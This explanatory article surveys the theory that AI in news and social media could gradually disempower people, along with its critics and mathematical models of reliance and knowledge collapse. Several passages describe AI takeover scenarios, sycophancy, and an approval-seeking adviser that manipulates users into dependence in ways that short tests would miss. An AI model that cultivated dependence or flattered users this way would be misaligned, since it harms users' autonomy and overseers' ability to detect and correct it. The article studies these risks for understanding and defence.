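# AI in news and social media and the risk that people lose control of their future

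## What human disempowerment means and how AI entered the news and social media

Human disempowerment is a state in which people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence the outcomes that shape their lives. Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause it. News and social media matter here because people need to know what is happening in a government, an economy or a culture before they can influence it. AI systems now write some of what people read, rank what they see, answer questions that once led readers to a publisher, and take part in public argument. They have become part of the information ecosystem, meaning the people, organisations and machines that produce, select, explain and pass on what a society knows.

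The definition follows *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which also describes two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, the milder of the two, people may stay well off, living on investments or state payments, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that still looks rich. Relative disempowerment could be hard to notice because strong growth would hide the change in who makes decisions.

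### Takeover, power grab and gradual loss

Writers on AI risk use similar words for a sudden takeover by AI, a seizure of power by a few people using AI, and a slow loss of influence that nobody planned.

In a sudden takeover, AI systems gain power against the wishes of the people who built them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares this to the coup in Chile on 11 September 1973. The military overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 percent, from 36 percent in 1970. People carried out that coup, but according to the paper, an autonomous AI agent with aims its developers never intended could conceivably organise something similar through remote coordination, with few warning signs.

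After a power grab, people are still in charge, though very few of them. Chile's president Salvador Allende could do little once the armed forces turned against him, and the plotters needed soldiers who would obey. A group with AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would presumably need fewer people's consent.

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI seizing power. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class such dangers as systemic because they arise from the way AI fits into society and no single actor intends them. One of their examples is epistemic erosion, the growing difficulty of telling truth from fiction as AI-generated content spreads. They distinguish systemic risks from misuse, where people set out to do harm, and from misalignment,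 where an AI system pursues the wrong goal. They also acknowledge that many real risks don't fit into a single category. For instance, a government could use the public's growing dependence on AI for news to entrench itself.

Good information would help against all of these, but to different degrees. Allende's voters knew well enough what was happening and could not stop it. The quality of the news matters most when people lose control gradually, because the loss would take years, during which they could notice it and object.

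"Loss of control" is an even looser term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, uses it only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared existing definitions and found that some implicitly include failures already occurring in today's systems, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent systems. In a wider usage, people have lost control when they cannot set goals for AI systems or for their own institutions, or cannot correct them when they go wrong. Only this wider usage applies to the news, because it includes cases where the public loses control of an institution such as its health ministry even though the ministry's computers work as designed.

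### Control as a loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the wider usage. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Getting a desired outcome does not count as control if it happened by luck, like winning a lottery, or would have happened anyway, like the sun rising tomorrow.

On this account, whoever is in control needs four things. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working control loop, in which they sense the state of the world, decide what to do, intervene, and sense again. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety. And the people or machines working for them must pursue goals that fit the controller's. A thermostat is the textbook example of a control loop, and Chin and colleagues apply the same scheme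 to companies, electorates and humanity as a whole.

Suppose the people of a town want safe treatment, but their hospital is failing. Deaths after surgery rise, a reporter obtains the figures, and the local paper prints them. Voters press their representatives, and the health ministry replaces the managers. A year later new figures come out, and if deaths have not fallen, the voters try something else. The townspeople need information first to discover the problem and then to learn whether the remedy worked.

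Chin and colleagues list several ways in which sensing can fail, and each could happen in the town. The local newspaper may have closed, leaving no one to report on the hospital. The only figures may be two years old, or national averages too coarse to reveal one bad ward. Bias is harder to detect. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that plans its routes using data from people who use its timetable app, and so cuts services that elderly passengers rely on. A ministry that judged hospitals by online reviews would make the same mistake.

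Unlike a fault elsewhere in the loop, a fault in sensing can also keep people from noticing it. Voters can complain if they see the ministry refusing to act, but they won't know to complain if they never hear about the deaths. Worse, voters with a false picture of the hospital may reason well and still vote for something that moves them further from what they want. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, two pioneers of the field, showed that a good regulator must have a good model of the thing it regulates.

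This definition may seem too broad. If control means getting what one set out to get, people lose it whenever they miss a train, as Chin and colleagues accept. They answer that one must always specify who has lost control and at what level, since a loss at a low level often leaves higher goals intact. That seems right, but it means that an instance of lost control is not by itself evidence of a coming catastrophe. Whether a failure amounts to disempowerment depends mainly on whether people can still notice and repair it.

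Other theorists doubt that anyone controls a society. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, argued in 2025 that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives these critics recommend, such as observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions, come close to what they themselves mean by control. Much of the disagreement is about words, but it does affect how to measure what people lose to AI. Voters only ever had partial and clumsy influence over their hospital, so any loss should be measured against that influence rather than full control.

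### Four roles for AI in what people know

AI enters the loop in four roles. It writes content, ranks it, answers questions from it and takes part in discussion.

Writing is the most familiar use of AI in news and social media. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans read as mockery of the country's democracy movement. A boycott followed, and the chief executive lost his job. Chin and colleagues report that, according to the company's own investigation, staff had allegedly asked a generative AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with an existing slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and the offending line reportedly went in later without review. A newsroom that rushes its checks of machine-written text runs the same risk.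 The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found no effect of AI on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations, such as writing.

Ranking is less visible to the people it affects. A social media platform has far more posts than anyone can read, so a ranking algorithm determines which ones each user sees and in what order. X, formerly Twitter, uses a neural network to rank posts in its "For You" feed. In a field experiment with roughly 5,000 users, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that this feed changed political attitudes. If a feed changes what people care about, it affects how they set their goals as well as what they sense, and the townspeople might stop thinking of the hospital as a problem worth voting on.

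A reader who once searched for "hospital deaths" and clicked on a newspaper's article may now read an AI summary, a machine-written answer that a search engine shows above or instead of links. In a case about Google's version, AI Overviews, reported in 2026, a German court held that a company is liable for damage when its AI generates new statements that do not appear directly in the sources. Readers can also ask an AI assistant, a conversational system such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. By February 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That count includes all kinds of work and study, so it is only an upper limit on the number of people who get news from AI.

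AI systems also take part in discussions, openly as assistants and sometimes covertly through accounts that look human. In controlled debates on political and social questions, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had basic demographic details about the person it was debating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI companion apps, which offer conversation and company, have tens of millions of users. It describes real-world use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread.

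A few companies supply the models behind much of this activity. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three firms held 88 percent of the market in which businesses pay for access to large language models. When reporters make different mistakes, readers can check one account against another, but reporters who all rely on the same model may well share its errors.

### How a language model works, and why it can be wrong

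A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During pretraining, the developer runs the text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong, until the model can produce text that resembles what it has processed. During post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and with ratings of its answers to make it useful in conversation.

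Resembling true text is a different thing from being true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were correct. Their proof starts from an easier task, that of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can serve as such a sorter, because one can look up how probable the model makes each statement and accept those above a threshold. So a model that wrote almost nothing false would also have to be good at sorting. Formally,

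err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of statements it sorts wrongly in a test made up half of valid statements and half of errors, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. With birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the |V|/|E| term is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small too after pretraining. What remains is roughly twice the sorting error.

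Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that is missing from its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Facts in local news can be as rare in training text as a person's birthday. For example, the number of deaths on one hospital ward last winter may have appeared in a single article or in none.

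Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model gets for admitting ignorance. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong.

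*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some possible inputs. But their definition counts any mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer, so "I don't know" would seem to count as a hallucination, though it does a news reader much less harm than an invented figure. The paper also cites evidence from Kadavath and colleagues that larger models carry fairly reliable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The people who train a model therefore have partial control over how often it presents a guess as fact.

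The developer of an AI assistant also shapes much else about its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of post-training, people rate the model's responses, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The developer selects the raters and writes their guidelines, and can later retrain the model or place standing instructions ahead of every user's question. Such a change reaches all users at once, and they may learn of it only from its effects. Stella Laurenzo, the director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, publicly complained in 2026 that her team was getting worse results for the same effort after a February update to Anthropic's Claude. Her team writes software and could measure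 the difference, but someone asking about a hospital usually has nothing to check an answer against.

### What the evidence can show

Theory and formal models describe mechanisms by showing what would follow if certain assumptions held, as with the bound on false statements. They don't establish whether those assumptions describe the world. Experiments can establish causes. If a researcher switches a feed on for some users and off for others, the difference in their opinions can be attributed to the feed, but only over the weeks or months that the experiment lasts. Measurements of deployed systems can show, for example, how many articles a machine wrote or how many answers contained errors, but not what readers did as a result. Conversation logs and documented cases are closer to ordinary life. They can capture situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs stop being accurate, their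 value judgements stop being their own, or their actions stop fitting their values in a given situation. However, a striking case is a poor guide to how common such losses are.

None of these methods observes the long-run outcome. An experiment might find that an AI summary leaves voters misinformed about their hospital this month, but no experiment can yet show whether the town will still be able to repair its hospital in thirty years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on AI risks as uneven, with robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media but a reliance on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future systems. Policymakers may adopt measures that do nothing or do harm if they act early, or leave their societies exposed if they wait for proof.

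## The theoretical argument that people could lose influence over their own culture

Governments, economies and cultures have always needed people to run them. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that these systems serve people in large part because of this need, and that AI could remove it. If machines do the work, write the news and keep people company, institutions will have less and less reason to give people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

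### Why institutions serve people at present

On this theory, institutions stay tied to human interests in two ways. Explicit alignment consists of deliberate acts, such as voting or cancelling a newspaper subscription. Implicit alignment comes from an institution's need for human labour and thought. A health ministry that wanted to hide deaths at a failing hospital would need clerks to alter the figures and doctors to keep quiet, and any of them might refuse or tell a reporter. Similarly, a newspaper owner who wanted to print propaganda would need journalists willing to write it. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

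Losing implicit alignment would also weaken explicit alignment, because a government that needs neither its citizens' work nor their taxes can more easily ignore their votes. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from oil or other resources. In the forum discussion of Jan Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a follow-up to the paper, one participant argued that a ruler who needs skilled workers will pay for schools and roads, but a ruler with gold mines near a port can do without them. Norway has remained a democracy despite earning a great deal from oil since the 1970s, but it was already one before it found the oil.

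Another critic objected that many rich people contribute neither labour nor thought and still get their way. They can because other people run the courts, banks and companies that honour their claims. The theory's critics and defenders disagree about whether these institutions would still honour those claims if machines replaced the people running them.

### Ideas as competitors for human minds

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. A story, a recipe, a moral rule or a rumour exists in many versions. People copy some versions, often changing them as they do, and forget others. The versions that people copy most become common, whether or not anyone planned it.

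An idea can spread well without being true or useful. A rumour that a surgeon was drunk may travel further than an accurate account of the hospital's staffing because it makes a better story. But ideas have always depended on people to pass them on, and this kept culture roughly in line with human welfare, because an idea that ruined the people who held it lost its means of spreading. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

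This filter was never strict, because a very harmful idea could still spread if its carriers lived long enough to pass it on. Foot-binding crippled girls in China for centuries, and it survived because those girls lived to bind their daughters' feet. The filter guaranteed only that a culture which destroyed its own people would stop spreading. That is enough for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the outcome they fear most is human extinction or something close to it.

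### What changes when machines make and select culture

Earlier media technologies, such as the printing press, changed how far and how fast ideas travelled, but people still did the writing and the reading. Now one AI system can write an article, another can decide who sees it, and a third can summarise it for a reader or be trained on it. In principle, an idea could pass through these systems many times with hardly anyone thinking about it. Its spread would then depend more on how well it suited the systems and less on the welfare of the people who believed it.

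Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with "Sydney", the persona of a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Sydney argued with users and told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. Microsoft restricted the chatbot within days, but transcripts and articles about it stayed on the web, and later models trained on such text could imitate the character. So a pattern of behaviour can pass from one model to another through public writing without any developer intending it. But it was mostly people who spread Sydney, because they found it funny or alarming, so the case is better evidence that models can carry culture than that machines already select which culture spreads.

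As a separate concern, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change until people can no longer learn to defend themselves in time. Many people now recognise an email from a stranger who promises them a fortune, but only after years of other people losing money. If a persuasive technique lasted only a few weeks before a better one replaced it, warnings about it would always be out of date. How fast is too fast depends on how quickly culture changes and how quickly people learn. Anyone building a formal model has to specify these rates, which a verbal argument can leave open.

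The distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment applies to culture too. In the relative case, people would still write novels and argue about politics, but AI systems would produce most of what shaped a society's beliefs. In the absolute case, people could no longer understand the culture around them well enough to protect themselves, or it would lead them to adopt beliefs and habits that harmed them.

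Relative disempowerment might be pleasant, and some people would accept it. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) largely endorses the paper. In a discussion of the review, one reader described an "okayish" future in which people might live like housecats, cared for by more powerful creatures whose activities they could not understand. Whether that would be a catastrophe is partly a question of values, which evidence about media will not settle.

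### How media, money and the state affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same change would also weaken a society's ability to use politics or spending to correct what it dislikes about its culture. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence public opinion, for instance by advertising or buying media outlets. Public opinion affects which rules a legislature passes, and favourable rules bring the companies more profit. A state that relies on taxes from AI companies also has less reason to listen to citizens who object.

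The state could step in to protect human culture, perhaps by restricting machine-made content or paying for human work. But it would then have to decide which culture deserved protection just as it came to need its citizens less, and a government with that authority can favour whatever keeps it in office.

In his follow-up, Kulveit writes that when people are told automation could strip them of economic power, they tend to answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he asks why the state would still care, they point to democratic values, and when he explains how culture might drift, they go back to an economic or political solution. He calls this a shell game and concedes that each answer is reasonable alone, but all of them assume that some other institution will go on needing people.

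That is a fair criticism of the replies, but it doesn't prove that every institution will fail together. The links between institutions can also work in people's favour, as when a newspaper exposes a minister and the scandal leads to a better law. Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion but doubts that taxation matters much to representation, and he thinks ordinary people already have little effective influence. He puts more weight on the fact that those in power still need ordinary people around to do the work.

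### Earlier statements of the idea

Parts of the argument are older than the paper. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contrasted persuading people with helping them. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help worked. Because machine learning is very good at finding whatever raises a measurable score, Christiano expected it to widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what people care about.

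Christiano applied this to institutions. Police could reduce complaints by suppressing them, and legislators could pass laws that only seem to solve problems, while the public grows less able to perceive the problems. At first people would notice and choose better measures, but eventually the system would become too complex for them to correct. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. He called this "going out with a whimper".

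Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's essay as a case against sudden disempowerment, but a reader of their paper pointed out that this is inaccurate. The second half of the essay describes AI systems that seek influence and cause an abrupt collapse. Christiano presented both halves as what happens if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that even succeeding at this would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

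In a 2020 forum post called *Persuasion Tools*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether AI could cause people to lose control of the future just by making persuasion more effective, without being generally intelligent or having goals of its own. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse a large transfer of work to machines. He said that once people had handed the work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions the possibility that AI could make the world too complex for people to understand and shape, but sets it aside to study takeover.

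### Whether honest assistants would warn people

The most developed objection comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in the forum discussion of the paper. He argues that if developers learn, at little extra cost, to build AI systems that faithfully serve particular people, those people could ask the systems what would happen under various ways of governing AI. They would then reject any approach that would lead to everyone losing power. They wouldn't need to be public-spirited to do this, because shareholders, board members and politicians all have selfish reasons to keep their power.

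This objection applies directly to the news. If an assistant answered questions about a hospital accurately, and mentioned unprompted that the local paper had stopped covering it, it would fix the gap in public knowledge that makes a gradual loss hard to notice.

One reply is that a warning may not help people who cannot act together. A newspaper publisher might learn from her assistant that replacing reporters with machines will leave the public ignorant, and replace them anyway because her competitors already have. One of the paper's authors told Greenblatt that the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's review, an author compared people to monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have loyal human representatives, but other people in the city earn more and bid for the land, until even monkeys with investments have to sell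 and then go broke paying rent. The same author was uncertain, and said the answer depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

Kulveit also questions whom the assistant would serve. Greenblatt's argument works best if each person has an AI that faithfully represents them, but large companies and governments build the most capable systems and decide whom they serve. By the time an assistant is capable enough to give the warning, weaker systems may already have changed the incentives of the institution that trains it.

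Another participant in the discussion of the paper argued that some users would rather not have anyone question their beliefs, and that an assistant that respects this wish is doing what they want. He called this a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that satisfies unwise preferences will not create wisdom out of nothing. The sycophancy of today's assistants is already a mild form of this problem. A developer could build an assistant that challenges its users for their own good, but then the developer would be deciding what is good for them.

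Greenblatt conceded that some people might use AI to seize power, that power could become extremely unequal, and that society might reason badly because developers had trained AI systems to reason badly. He still doubted that organisations run by very powerful people would delude those people before they ever asked for advice. His objection therefore counts against the claim that all humans would lose control. It is much weaker against the claim that most people would, because a few owners of AI companies could keep their power while most people lost theirs.

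### Whether audiences would notice and choose otherwise

A second critic in the same discussion argued that people will still be able to choose what they read and watch. He expected AI to improve all kinds of media, whether they favour peace or conflict, with no strong bias towards content that disempowers people. He asked why, if media had brainwashed a tenth of the population into preferring golden statues of AI gods to food, the rest would not notice and resist.

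One of the paper's authors replied that the theory never assumed people would lose the ability to choose, and was unsure why that ability would protect them. A reader can choose only from what is on offer, and may have good reasons to prefer a machine-written digest every morning without wanting the local paper to close. The author also expected much of the harm to come from facts selected and arranged to mislead, rather than from outright lies. Another participant warned that by the time the harm was obvious, people might already have lost some of their ability to recognise it.

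The critic's stronger objection is that the theory lacks a concrete story. He asked for a simple scenario of plausible steps in which power ends up with machines whose values no human shares, and said he could not construct one himself. Readers of Kulveit's follow-up made similar requests. One of them supplied a story and put the chance of anything roughly like it at 0.1 percent. Any detailed prediction is improbable, so a low probability for one story is only weak evidence against the theory as a whole. But without a worked example, it is hard to check whether the steps fit together, especially the step from a distorted culture to owners and politicians who no longer protect their own interests.

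### False alarms and older losses

People have worried about new media since at least Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would weaken memory and give people the appearance of wisdom. A commenter on Kulveit's follow-up argued that many earlier technologies drew similar complaints, and that life has mostly improved over at least 600 years. Economists make a narrower version of this argument when they accuse people who fear mass unemployment of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that the amount of work is fixed.

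Defenders of the argument reply that writing, printing and broadcasting all left people with work that only people could do, and AI might not. That would be a real difference, but it depends on a forecast about AI. Past false alarms are a reason to want good evidence that machines are displacing people as makers and judges of culture, and to be wary of treating every harm from AI as a step towards disempowerment.

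Other critics believe that ordinary people lost much of their influence long ago. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002, and concluded in 2014 that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally loses. One reader discussing Kulveit and colleagues' paper argued that companies and bureaucracies had been taking power from people well before AI, and that people had prospered even though these institutions served them poorly.

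The paper acknowledges that no institution serves people perfectly. One participant answered that a bureaucracy run by people at least has to keep some of them healthy and willing to work, which gives them bargaining power that AI could take away. If the critics are right about the past, the theory needs some revision, because people's dependence on institutions that ignore them would be an old problem that AI makes worse.

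### Proposed remedies and measurements

Kulveit and colleagues sort their remedies into four groups. They want researchers to measure human influence, so that people can notice a decline. They suggest limiting AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of certain decisions, taxing AI-generated revenue, and encouraging norms that favour human participation. To strengthen people's own influence, they propose faster and more representative democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests. Finally, they call for research on how to keep a whole civilisation aligned with human interests, which they regard as a different problem from aligning one AI system.

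For culture, they propose tracking how much of the most widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems become, and how the spread of ideas is changing. Researchers have begun to estimate AI's share of the text in newspapers and online. That share alone is a rough guide to influence, because a machine-written weather report counts as much as a machine-written editorial, and a feed of posts written entirely by people would score zero even if an algorithm decided which posts anyone saw. How ideas spread is closer to what the theory is about, but it is also the hardest to quantify.

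The remedies have weaknesses that follow from the theory. If keeping people in charge is a competitive disadvantage, a company or country that limits AI alone will fall behind, so the limits need wide agreement. Mowshowitz thinks that stopping people from using AI systems would be much harder than stopping companies from developing them. AI delegates resemble the faithful assistants in Greenblatt's objection and would raise the same doubts about who builds them and whether their users listen. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

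## Mathematical models of reliance, narrowing knowledge and lock-in

Researchers have built mathematical models of several processes that the argument for gradual disempowerment depends on, including a person's growing reliance on an adviser, the narrowing of what a society knows, and how people and language models can reinforce each other's mistakes. They did not fit these models to data on news audiences, so the results are not forecasts.

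### Reliance on an adviser that can only talk

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that an AI system that can only give advice is safe in a single exchange, because the person can ignore it, but not over a long relationship. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route herself. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

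The model tracks one number, e, which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes with each round of conversation:

e(next) = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

Here h measures how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance, and d measures how fast reliance fades. The factor 1 − e is there because messages can only add to reliance where behaviour is still independent.

Suppose h is 0.1, d is 0.02, and a reader starts with no reliance on an assistant for news. After one round e is 0.1, after two it is 0.19, and after ten it is about 0.60. Growth slows as e rises, and e settles at h/(h + d), or 0.83, where each round's gain equals its loss. If the assistant stopped building reliance after the tenth round, e would take about 34 more rounds to fall by half.

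Whether an adviser would build reliance depends on its reward. Oberman considers an adviser that maximises the user's approval and chooses between two kinds of message. A plain message is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A cultivating message is engaging or flattering and builds reliance, but it is slightly less useful. It therefore gets a little less approval now but raises approval later, because a user who defers to the adviser questions its answers less and rates them higher. Oberman assumes that deference has this effect, which is consistent with records of users approving of replies that disempower them.

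In the paper's main example, a cultivating message loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval and raises e by at most 0.01. Each unit of e adds one unit of approval to every later round, and the adviser weights each round's approval at 95 percent of the previous round's. Reliance doesn't fade during a session. A cultivating message at the start of a 15-round session gains about 0.097 units over the remaining 14 rounds, slightly less than it loses. In a 16-round session, it gains about 0.102. The best policy therefore uses cultivating messages in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round sessions.

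If the relationship had no end, the same message would return 0.19, and the formula implies that the adviser would go on cultivating until e reached about 0.47. An adviser that weighted each round at 99 percent of the one before would continue to about 0.90. Both advisers seek only approval. A developer who tested such a system only in short sessions would miss this behaviour, which appears only when the relationship is long enough. However, the result assumes that the adviser plans for approval many rounds ahead. Training that rates one reply at a time encourages such planning much less than training that rewards a model when users keep coming back.

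### What a cap and a memory reset can fix

According to Oberman, checking each message separately doesn't help. A message can change a person's behaviour only to the extent, e, that the person already follows the advice. Every message therefore passes a test that sets the limit at the current value of e, even while e keeps rising.

An external cap that holds e below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversation, limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but the guarantee is weak over long periods. In the units of the model, the loss is at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each round relative to the one before. With γ at 0.95, the bound is informative only if the cap is below 5 percent, because above that it exceeds the most the person could lose. A cap also leaves the adviser with a reason to cultivate reliance up to the limit, and it can't undo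 earlier harm, such as a town closing its hospital because of bad advice.

A memory reset returns e to its starting level after a set number of rounds. If the sessions are short enough, the adviser has no incentive to cultivate reliance. But a reset doesn't limit how much influence a very persuasive adviser could gain within one session, and it doesn't undo past harm. The result also depends on the person's reliance disappearing along with the memory. Deleting an assistant's record of past conversations would remove what it knows about a reader, but she might still believe it out of habit. Both safeguards also make the assistant less useful, since a cap limits good advice as well as bad and a reset makes the assistant forget what the user has told it.

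Oberman leaves out that people often learn from advice and then do something else. The driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose her own detour. Reliance in the model also depends only on how much the messages cultivate it, not on how good the advice is, whereas real readers sometimes drop a source that keeps misleading them. Both omissions probably make the model too pessimistic. The model is too optimistic in other ways, because it assumes that people's wants stay the same and that they keep skills they no longer use.

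An assistant that remembers its user and delivers the news every morning fits the model fairly well, especially if its developer trains it on users' approval. A companion app fits for the same reason. An AI summary shown to someone who searches once and leaves is more like a fifteen-round session. Even a benevolent assistant creates some risk, because a person who follows nearly all of its advice would struggle to resist if a new owner changed its instructions.

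The model describes one person and one adviser, and Oberman says its guarantees apply to each relationship, not to a whole system. Treating e as the share of a society's decisions that follow AI advice is an analogy. In a real town, people who ignore the assistant can warn those who don't. But thousands of people may use the same assistant and make the same mistake at once, and the officials who are supposed to impose the cap may rely on it too.

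### Cheap answers and narrowing knowledge

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) modelled what could happen if people rely on an assistant whose answers don't cover everything worth knowing. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and their view of what is available and worth finding. Even information that still exists can go unused, such as a report in an archive that everyone thinks isn't worth the trip.

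Peterson represents what there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In his simulation, 25 people decide each round whether to do research the traditional way, use a cheaper AI-assisted method, or do nothing. Traditional research draws a sample from anywhere on the curve, but the AI method draws only from the middle. The default range is within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out more than two-fifths of the curve.

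The simulation then estimates public knowledge from the 100 most recent samples, whichever method produced them. Each person's reward depends on how much their sample improves the public estimate. People can't know in advance how useful a sample will be, so they judge each method by its recent results. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the public estimate to be the full range of knowledge, and the AI's limits tighten to match.

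Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, for identical curves, to 1, for curves that don't overlap. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI cost the same as traditional research, 0.22 when AI was 20 percent cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price. Each person who used the cheaper AI saved money but also pulled public knowledge towards the middle.

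Much of this result depends on the generations. Without them, the public loses the tails once and the loss doesn't grow over time. Peterson suggests that a generation could also stand for a step in a chain of AI systems, such as an AI summary of an AI-written article that draws on an AI-edited encyclopedia. In the news, such a chain could form within a day. The narrowing is also milder if people quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable, and it almost disappears if the AI covers two standard deviations on either side of the average.

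Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Everything in the tails of Peterson's curve is true, but many rare claims on the real internet are false, and an assistant that ignores them may help its users. The model may be too hopeful in assuming that people earn a reward for rare knowledge that improves what the public knows. A reporter who finds out how many patients died on one ward may earn very little from it, particularly if readers get the number from an AI summary. Peterson says that protecting diverse information means paying attention to the income of the journalists who produce it.

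To test whether language models favour the middle, Peterson asked four of them what human well-being depends on, according to philosophers. He used several versions of the question, most of which asked for diverse answers. The models mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and the Persian philosopher Avicenna only 57 times. Aristotle deserves a prominent place in the answers. They became much more varied when Peterson asked about particular regions of the world, but a reader has to know that a tradition exists before she can ask about it.

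Those models are now old, and newer ones seem to be better. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* covers 27 models and 155 topics relating to 12 countries. Newer models tended to make more varied claims, but nearly all still offered less variety than a basic web search. Letting models look up documents before answering increased the variety, though how much depended on the country.

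Looking up documents helps less if the documents repeat a model's answers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films ever made and then writes the article herself. Software that detects AI-written text would find nothing, although the list came from the model. Journalists copied each other's lists long before AI, but a model makes the copies much easier to produce. Gaps in coverage can also affect politics. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) connects them to agenda-setting, the media's long-studied influence on which issues the public considers important.

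### When good advice discourages learning

In Peterson's model, the AI's answers are too narrow. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) show in the working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that knowledge could collapse even if the AI's advice were excellent. They distinguish general knowledge, which a whole community shares, from knowledge of one's own circumstances. People need both to make good decisions, and the effort of learning tends to produce both. For example, a patient who reads up on knee surgery to choose a hospital may discover that the local one has a high infection rate and tell her neighbours.

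If an assistant tells a patient which hospital suits her, she is better off but has less reason to read about hospitals. Her neighbours lose what she would have told them, and she has no reason to take that loss into account. In the model, if the advice is accurate enough and good advice reduces people's effort to learn by enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. Society can therefore do better with moderately accurate personal advice than with very accurate advice. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the model.

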